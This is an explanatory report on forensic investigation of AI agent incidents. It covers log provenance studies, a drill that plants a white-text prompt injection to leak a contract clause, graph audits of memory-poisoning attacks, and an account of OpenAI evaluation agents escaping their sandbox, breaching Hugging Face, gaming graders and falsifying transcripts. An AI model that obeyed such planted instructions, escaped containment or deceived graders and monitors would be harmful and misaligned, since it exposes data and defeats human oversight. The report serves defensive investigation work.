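The researchers gave a model the tool log and the agent's explanation, but not the user's request, so the first question has no answer. The answer to the second is the result of the file read, which contains the number. The third also needs a table that connects "in-3" to a record. If H is the set of earlier records containing the number, B the set of identifiers that the agent cited, and m the table, the answer is

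J = H ∩ m(B)

or the records that appear both in H and among the cited ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly gave the file read as its answer to the third question, both with and without the table. Without the table, the answer was a guess, because "in-3" could have been the user's request or some other input. The table supported the answer because anyone could look up "in-3" and find the same record.

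The test covered 64 such cases from saved runs in a simulated bank, and two models read each one. In 28 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table, but the models rarely answered that it was impossible to tell. In the other 36, the table did not change the justified answer, for example because the agent had cited nothing.

| Reader | Table supplied | Supported findings | Justified "can't tell" | Unsupported claims | Correct guesses among them |
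|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Twenty-two of Sonnet's 26 guesses were right, but an investigator couldn't tell from the log which four were wrong. Asking a second model wouldn't resolve this either, because in 11 cases both models made the same correct but unsupported claim.

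Scoring only correct answers would have missed most of the table's benefit. Over all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers to the third question matched the complete record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it. The supplied evidence justified 26 answers without the table and 49 with it, including justified refusals to answer.

The researchers also wrote a simple program that searches earlier records for the exact account number, looks up the cited identifiers in the table, and reports "insufficient evidence" when a table it needs is missing. It made no errors in the 64 cases, as expected, because the researchers derived the reference answers by the same kind of rule. Still, the result shows that checking a citation doesn't require a language model. Like any text search, the program would miss a value that the agent had reworded.

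The study covers only 64 cases, drawn from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Each model answered once per version of the evidence, with its extended reasoning switched off. The researchers added Sonnet after seeing Luna's results. They removed the table themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real systems lose such links. No human investigators took part, and trained ones might guess less often or more often than the models did.

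### Records and the links between them

The two experiments have different weaknesses, but both indicate that an investigator needs the links between records as well as the records. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the source links, they could no longer identify the cause in half the runs, even though the tools had run in the same order. The table in the banking study added no text from any document or request, but it made it possible to check claims that had been unsupported.

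In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in existing logging methods, most of which record single calls to models and tools in detail but record the relationships between agents and components less consistently.

Links are also easy to lose after the harness has recorded them. A responder who exports 50 relevant records for the company's lawyers may leave out the table that connects them because it looks like technical clutter. The export should include every identifier table that the selected records depend on and list anything the responder left out.

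### How far to trust a model that reads logs

A long agent run can fill hundreds of pages, so security teams will often want a model to read the records. Models are still unreliable at identifying the cause of a failure, though their accuracy depends heavily on the logs they are given. Many studies use Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 2025, the best of the first three methods tried on it found the responsible step in 14.2 per cent of cases. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backward through dependencies, reached 29.1 per cent on the longer, hand-crafted runs.

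The form of the log also affects accuracy. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept the model the same and gave it a structured graph of which step influenced which, along with access to the underlying log. Accuracy on the shorter, automatically generated runs rose from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent. Using a larger model is a less dependable way to improve accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from model size when it simply asked models to name the failing step.

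A confident wrong answer is worse for an investigator than no answer. Zhu and Pu tested for such answers with pairs of traces in which different steps had caused the failure but everything visible to the model was identical. The models therefore had no basis for naming a single cause, and their instructions told them to say so. The table gives the share of cases in which they named one anyway.

| Model | Told to abstain if unsure | Also told to rule out other causes first |
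|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

With the stricter instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer 34 per cent of the questions that did have an answer, up from 24 per cent. None of the five models named a cause when the traces contained very little information. They made their unsupported claims when the log was detailed but lacked the one detail that mattered, which is probably the more common situation in a company that has worked on its logging.

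A team can therefore let a model find candidate records and propose an explanation, and have a program check every identifier the model cites. An analyst should decide any remaining questions, and "the records don't show this" should be an acceptable answer.

### A drill with a planted document

The purchasing company can test its own logs by planting a harmless document and asking someone to investigate the result. The investigator shouldn't have built the system, because a developer fills gaps in the log from memory without noticing.

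1. The organiser writes a fake contract with no real data in it and puts an invented word, such as "brimmelock", in clause 8. A second invented word goes into an e-mail from an outside mailbox that the company controls. White text in the e-mail tells the assistant to send clause 8 to another mailbox that the company controls.
2. Two employees who know about the drill receive the e-mail. One asks the assistant to summarise it and check it against the contract. The other asks only for a summary, an hour later. They use the live system, because a test system may log more than the live one.
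3. A third employee makes a harmless request that also sends mail, so that the responder has an innocent session to rule out.
4. The organiser writes the answer key from evidence outside the harness, such as the mail server's log, the message in the receiving mailbox and recordings of the employees' screens.
5. The responder receives a short report of the kind that an outsider might send: "One of your contract clauses arrived at this address this morning." They then answer the seven questions from the logs alone and cite the records behind each answer.

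The answer key has to come from outside the harness, because the harness may have failed to record something, and a key taken from its log would have the same gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain over the harness's own log revealed none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

Two people should separately write the answer key for questions about the cause, then compare their versions. The experts who labelled the 220 failed runs agreed only moderately on which step was decisive, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

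The model may ignore the white text. If it does, the organiser can have the harness insert a prepared tool call in place of the model's reply, because the drill tests the records rather than the model's resistance to attack. An ignored instruction is also worth investigating, since the responder should be able to show that the assistant read the e-mail and sent nothing.

In later, harder drills, the organiser could plant an instruction that enters memory and takes effect three weeks later, or make a session long enough for compaction to drop a condition. They could also remove one identifier table from the responder's copy of the logs, so that the right answer to at least one question is "the records don't show this". The company then learns whether its responders, or the model that helps them, guess when the records lack the answer.

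### Scoring the drill

Each answer needs two marks, one for whether it matches the answer key and one for whether the cited records support it. To judge support, a second person receives only those records and tries to reach the same answer. Each record must share an identifier with the next, so nearly identical timestamps alone don't count as a link.

The purchasing company's first drill might go like this.

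| Question | Responder's answer | Matches key | Supported | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | First employee's request, instruction from the e-mail | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| What did the model read? | The e-mail and the fake contract | Yes | No, contract matched by time only | 20 |
| What did it do? | One mailbox read, one search, one message | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| With what authority? | "The records don't show this" | – | – | 35 |
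| What data left? | Clause 8, to the outside mailbox | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Who else is affected? | Nobody | No | No | 40 |
| Is it still happening? | Yes, the e-mail is still in the mailbox | Yes | Yes | 15 |

The responder answered six of the seven questions in 137 minutes and supported four of those answers. A company that scored answers only for correctness would report five out of seven and overlook that the link to the contract was missing.

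The responder who gives the fourth answer is right not to guess, so it counts as a failure of the log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this result as a third verdict on a rule, beside "complied" and "violated". The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never contains, no number of records can show whether the agent followed it. For example, if the company never logs approvals, it could log every message for a year and still be unable to check a rule that contract terms need approval.

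The clock should start when the report arrives and keep running while the responder waits for a password or a colleague's approval to open the stored text. These waits also slow the response in a real incident, and they may last longer than the reading. Recording waiting and working time separately helps, because reducing each requires different changes.

Seven answers are too few to show that one version of the log is better than another. A rise from four supported answers to five may only mean that the second responder was more experienced. The percentages show roughly how well the company's logs answer the questions, but the list of failures is more useful because most of them can be traced to a particular log field.

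### Typical failures and the missing fields

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it, or whether the message contained private data. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's first e-mail, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent message, an auditor can't tell a routine e-mail from an attempt to get around the block.

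| What happens in the drill | What the records lack |
|---|---|
| The responder finds the message but not the employee behind it | Session identifier or delegated token in the mail server's log |
| Nobody can tell whether the employee or the e-mail supplied the recipient | Text of the context, with a source for each piece |
| The responder names the right contract by comparing times | Document identifier and version, linked to the search that found it |
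| The assistant had permission to send mail, but the reason this message passed is unclear | Policy rule, its version and the arguments it tested |
| A second attempt looks like a first | Refused calls and retries |
| The log has two payments and one approval | Count of how often the harness used the approval |
| The message went out, but its sensitivity is unknown | Stored text of the message, or its sensitivity label |
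| The responder overlooks the second employee | Message ID of the e-mail in every session that read it |
| An instruction in a summary looks like the employee's own | Link from the summary to the messages it replaced |
| The responder wrongly concludes that no memory played a part | Explicit entry for "none loaded" |

A responder can also fail to find text that was recorded, perhaps because they lack permission to read the field or because the text sits in a cloud Region that nobody thought to search. The organiser can check for this by searching every store for the two invented words. If "brimmelock" turns up in a log that the responder never opened, the company needs to improve its instructions for responders rather than add another field.

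The organiser can use the same search to clean up after the drill. They should delete the e-mail, the fake contract and any memory entry that contains either word, because a planted instruction left in memory could affect a real request later. They should keep the log entries, because deleting them would break the hash chain, and add a separate note that the entries belong to a drill.

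## Investigating an incident from the records

During an incident, records reach their deletion date, employees clear out their mailboxes, and the next request may repeat the leak, so the order of the work matters. For most incidents, a suitable order is to preserve the records, identify the harmful effect, trace back from it to the input that caused it, trace forward from that input to other sessions, contain the attack, and report it.

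### The six steps

To preserve the records, the responder suspends automatic deletion in every place that may hold evidence: the record store, the content store, the provider's log, the mail server and the document store. They then copy the relevant records, including the identifier tables that connect them, and compare the log's newest fingerprint with the anchored one. A restart may erase the context of an open session, so the responder exports open sessions before anyone restarts the harness. If a vendor runs the model or one of the tools, the company should ask the vendor the same day to keep its logs.

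The harmful effect should be one specific event, such as a message, a payment or an overwritten account number. The best evidence for it is a log that the harness can't edit, such as a mail server's log showing that a message went out. An alert about a suspected injection is weaker evidence because it shows only that some text looked suspicious, and the model may have ignored that text.

From that event, the responder follows the links back through the tool call, the model call and the context to the point where the text entered from outside. If the trace leads to a memory entry, a summary or another agent's message, the responder has to keep going, because each of these was made from earlier material. The source may also be something few people would consider a document. Microsoft cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which the hostile instructions were in a calendar invitation, and Gemini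 read them while answering harmless questions. If a link is missing, the responder records where the trace broke off and doesn't guess at the rest.

In the forward trace, the responder starts from the hostile text and looks for everyone else it reached. The responder searches for the sender, the outside address and any odd phrase as well as the fingerprint, then follows every memory entry and summary made from a match.

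Full containment comes after the forward trace because until then nobody knows how many copies there are. But if data may still be leaving, the responder should block the tool involved as soon as they identify it. A temporary block is easy to reverse and destroys no evidence, whereas deleting e-mails and memory entries can make the rest of the investigation impossible.

The report should give each finding together with the records behind it and the logs that the responder searched. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data left the company. If personal data did leave, the GDPR normally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can notify the authority before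 the investigation is finished and send further details later.

### The purchasing incident as a timeline

Suppose that 16 days after the purchasing request, a competitor of the supplier phones the purchasing manager to say that somebody has offered it the price terms of contract C-0417. The company now knows what leaked, but not when or how, or whether the assistant was involved.

| Time | Step | Record used | Result |
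|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Preserve | Retention settings, newest fingerprint and its anchor | Deletion suspended, fingerprints match |
| 10:30 | Pin down the effect | Tool-call records, mail server's entry 4F7A2, stored text 88130 | Clause 8 went to terms@outside.example |
| 10:35 | Temporary block | Policy decision for call C | `send_mail` now refuses outside addresses |
| 10:50 | Trace back | Context record of model call 3 | The address occurs only in e-mail 30177 |
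| 11:10 | Trace back | Mail server's log of incoming mail | The e-mail came from the supplier's real account |
| 11:20 | Trace forward | Context records of all sessions | 40 sessions read a copy |
| 12:00 | Trace forward | Tool calls and answers in those sessions | 9 sessions sent something out |
| 12:30 | Trace forward | Memory records | 2 sessions saved the instruction, and 3 later sessions loaded it |
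| 13:15 | Contain | Identifiers found since 10:30 | Copies, memory entries and one open session removed |
| 15:00 | Report | Outgoing texts and list of documents | Lawyers learn who received what |

The responder doesn't know the date of the leak, so at 10:30 they search the full 180 days for outgoing messages from sessions in which the assistant had read contract C-0417. Of the six they find, five went to colleagues and the sixth, call C, went outside the organization. If none had gone outside, the responder would next have checked the images and links in the assistant's answers, and considered whether an employee had leaked the contract without using the assistant.

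By 10:50, the responders know from the context record that the employee didn't supply the recipient, so the company can talk to the employee as a witness. Without that record, the company would probably have started by accusing the employee.

Investigators can use the incoming mail log to trace the instruction only as far as the supplier's account. The supplier may have written it, or someone may have hijacked his mailbox. Only the supplier's own logs can show which, so the incident report should leave that question open.

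The three sessions found at 12:30 never opened the e-mail, so searching only for its identifier would have missed them. None sent anything out of the company, so they don't change the earlier estimate of 4 to 23 exposed documents. But one is still open, and the assistant could act on the instruction when the employee sends another message.

### What each record allows the company to contain

With exact records, the company can remove the attack without stopping the assistant for everyone. The right-hand column shows what the company would have to do without those records.

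| Record | Containment step it allows | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the e-mail in each context | Quarantine every copy of that e-mail | Stop the assistant from reading outside mail |
| Source of each memory entry | Delete the two entries | Erase the memory of every user |
| Contexts of open sessions | End the one affected session | End all sessions |
| Token or account used for each call | Revoke the tokens of the affected users | Change the password of `svc-assistant`, which stops the assistant for everyone |
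| Tool, arguments and policy rule | Block outside recipients in `send_mail` | Disable the mail tool, or the whole assistant |
| Text and recipients of outgoing data | Notify the people and companies whose data left | Notify everyone whose data the assistant could reach |

The company should quarantine the e-mail rather than delete it, because the original with its white text is evidence against whoever wrote it. It should also deal with the copies, the memory entries and the open session at about the same time, since the assistant can still follow the instruction from any that remain.

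Revoking tokens would achieve little here, because nobody stole one. The assistant used its own permission, and the next session would get a new token. If the mail server's log had contained messages from `svc-assistant` that were missing from the application's records, changing the account's password would have been urgent, even if that stopped the assistant.

Before lifting the temporary block, the developers should test the new mail rule by replaying call C. The responder should repeat the forward search a day later. If the outside address appears in the context of a new session, a copy has survived somewhere.

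### Microsoft's playbook

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and applications built on Azure. Microsoft calls the steps, in order, scope, context and signal. A team can use the playbook without a known harmful event, starting with only an employee's name, a date or a suspicion about one alert.

According to the trade publication TechInformed, investigators use a table called `CopilotActivity` to build a timeline of each user's activity and to list the files, e-mails and calendar items that Copilot referenced. They use this list to judge how much data the incident affected, and compare unusual access with the company's classification of sensitive data.

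Investigators can use the list to find the document itself. If the purchasing company used Copilot, an investigator could look up who had asked about contract C-0417 and find one interaction that referenced both the contract and the supplier's e-mail. They would then open the e-mail and look for hidden text. The audit logs don't store the full text of prompts and answers, so the playbook directs investigators to separate Microsoft tools for those. Another Microsoft page, however, lists "prompt content" among the details in the same log, so a team should check how much text its own entries contain before an incident.

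A list of referenced items doesn't show which of them caused the action. An investigator can read one e-mail and one contract in a few minutes, but with 60 items, they may find hidden text in one and still not know whether the model acted on it. The list also has to be complete, and Copilot's wasn't always complete before Microsoft fixed an audit flaw in August 2025.

In the playbook, a value of "true" in the field `JailbreakDetected` means a possible attempt to get around the model's rules, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is worth checking, but heavy users, automated workflows and tests can produce as many. For Azure, investigators check whether someone listed access keys or changed a deployment within an hour of an alert about credentials in a model's answer. Even if nobody did, the company has to replace the exposed credentials.

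Investigators also look up which agents are active, which tools those agents can call, and which agents people can use without signing in. If an agent doesn't require a login, its records may never show who started an action.

The work depends on several licensed Microsoft products, and setting them up requires administrator rights. A company that first opens the playbook on the day of an incident may find that the records it needs don't exist.

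### Tracing through a graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, begin with a suspicious event and trace in both directions. They turn an agent's records into a graph, in which points stand for things such as an e-mail, a context, a decision, a tool call or a memory entry. Arrows show how one led to another, for example that a context read a memory entry. Each audit rule has four parts:

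R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

Here v_entry is the point where the audit starts, P_back is the path back to the source, P_fwd is the path forward to the effects, and C is the set of conditions that make the whole path a violation. A rule for the purchasing request could look like this.

| Part | Purchasing request |
|---|---|
| v_entry | Call C, the request to send mail |
| P_back | Call C, model call 3, position 7 of its context, e-mail 30177, the supplier's account |
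| P_fwd | Call C, the mail server's entry, the outside mailbox |
| C | Recipient comes only from an untrusted source, nobody approved the message, and the message went out |

The conditions keep the rule from flagging every message to an outsider. If the employee had typed the recipient's address, the path back would end at the employee and the first condition would fail. If the harness had refused the call, the last condition would fail, and the responder would record an attempted attack but no leak.

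Li and colleagues built the system as an add-on for OpenClaw and tested it on four attacks they reproduced themselves. In one, the attacker wrote a command to delete the agent's working folder and disguised it as a maintenance rule, which the agent saved to memory. In a later session, the agent loaded the entry and deleted the folder. The audit traced the deletion back to the memory entry. A separate trace, starting from the point where the agent saved that entry, led back to outside input.

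Another attack involved two agents. The first had malicious standing instructions and told the second to send e-mails without asking the user for confirmation. The second agent saved this to memory as if it were the user's preference. When the user later asked it to send an e-mail, it did so without confirming. The audit traced the memory entry back to the first agent and found the malicious instructions. An investigator who stopped at the memory entry would have concluded that the user had waived confirmation.

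In every test, the researchers already knew that an attack had occurred, so the results don't show how often the rules would flag harmless sessions. Some conditions are also hard to program. For example, the rule for a hijacked goal applies when the agent's goal departs from the original request, and a person or a model has to judge whether it does. Li and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the records, and they acknowledge that gaps in the records produce incomplete paths. They had to add recording code to OpenClaw to capture how it assembled its context, which customers can't do with Copilot.

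A team can combine the two methods. If it has only a name or a date, it can use Microsoft's order to help find the harmful event and then use the graph method to explain it, as far as the harness has recorded the links.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software, and it had disabled some safeguards for the test. The agents got out of their test environment and looked for the answers to the evaluation. The unreleased model did most of the damage.

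OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published reconstructions. They aren't fully independent, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the following signals.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Those leading the response in July did not grasp the messages' significance |
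| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, a search for reachable services on a network | On-call staff linked it to the evaluation and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | Alert after an internal server failed | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown agent system | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
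| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Credentials found by both companies matched | The companies recognised that they were investigating the same incident |

On 5 July, the responders preserved the server's storage, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to an OpenAI talk described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company also deleted the agents' messages. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI copied the storage before deleting the messages.

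The responders had found the harmful effect and contained it on that server. But the agents' messages connected the server to other test runs, and the people leading the response did not recognize the messages' significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring sensors. OpenAI connected the alert to the evaluation only during the investigation. If the alert had identified the evaluation run, responders would have known immediately what to stop.

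### How the two cases became one

Until 20 July, neither company could have explained the incident from its own records alone. Hugging Face had a record of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had records of misbehaving agents but, as of 19 July, no sign that they were connected to the intrusion Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

OpenAI's responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. These exact matches are far stronger evidence that the incidents were connected than the fact that both involved agents in the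 same month.

The match also mattered for containment, because only OpenAI could stop the agents. Hugging Face could close its own systems, and the last attacker action it recovered dates from 13 July, but the agents' test runs continued for another six days. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

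An organization may need the preserved records long after the investigation ends. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, where a combination of several signals revealed the attack. According to SANS, a security-training organisation, single alerts were not enough because each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

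While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used, then matched them with its own platform logs. The result, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, was about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. Reading them at one minute per action would have taken a person 293 hours. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent, took place on Saturday 11 July.

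The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. It also includes the agents' activity on other companies' systems before they reached Hugging Face, so the count begins on 9 July, although OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face from 11 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that analysis agents built on language models helped the company reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. SANS reports that the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like malware. It recommends rebuilding systems from clean copies instead of relying on a possibly false reconstruction. That makes sense for the machines, and Hugging Face did rebuild the affected ones, but finding out which data left still requires a reconstruction,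 with a person or a program checking the model's output.

Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeats this account without independently confirming it. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or say how many requests they blocked, and its business depends on downloadable models. Hugging Face's later technical report is consistent with the claim, since it credits GLM-5.2 with helping to decipher most of the attackers' encrypted material.

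Hugging Face therefore advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. This is sound advice even if only some hosted models refuse, because running the model in-house also keeps attack material and any stolen passwords in the logs inside the company. During a drill, the purchasing company could give its usual hosted model the log containing the supplier's white text and see whether the provider blocks it.

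Hugging Face also handled uncertainty well in public. In its first notice, on 16 July, it confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers or partners. Eleven days later, it reported that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluation.

### Would monitoring the reasoning have helped?

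OpenAI claims the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system examines the reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July, but focused it on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one.

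Some evidence supports the claim. When OpenAI later reviewed stored reasoning from millions of runs, it found that the models had written very openly about trying to deceive the test's automatic graders, so the reasoning did contain something to detect. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors receive.

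But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. It hasn't published how often the system raises false alarms, and a security team would soon ignore a monitor that paged it fifty times a night. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the claim. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it, so a less obvious attack might not show up there.

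An extra day's warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach and the outage alert six days before. OpenAI's new rule may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Paged staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under such a rule, staff might have paused the evaluation on 19 July, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, if they had known which runs to pause.

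### How far the case applies to other companies

OpenAI ran the models, the harness and the network, and had stored the models' reasoning. Most companies that use a hosted model have access to much less evidence. The evaluation lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the harness and standing instructions of its Codex coding tool reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than one per cent of the original level. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary business assistant would behave this way.

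The cause also differed from that in the purchasing case. No outsider planted an instruction, so an investigator who looked only for a hostile document would have found none. A backward trace ends at the task that OpenAI had set. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. On 27 June, on-call staff already knew the agents were exchanging messages but still judged that the evaluation could continue, so better records would not have changed that decision.
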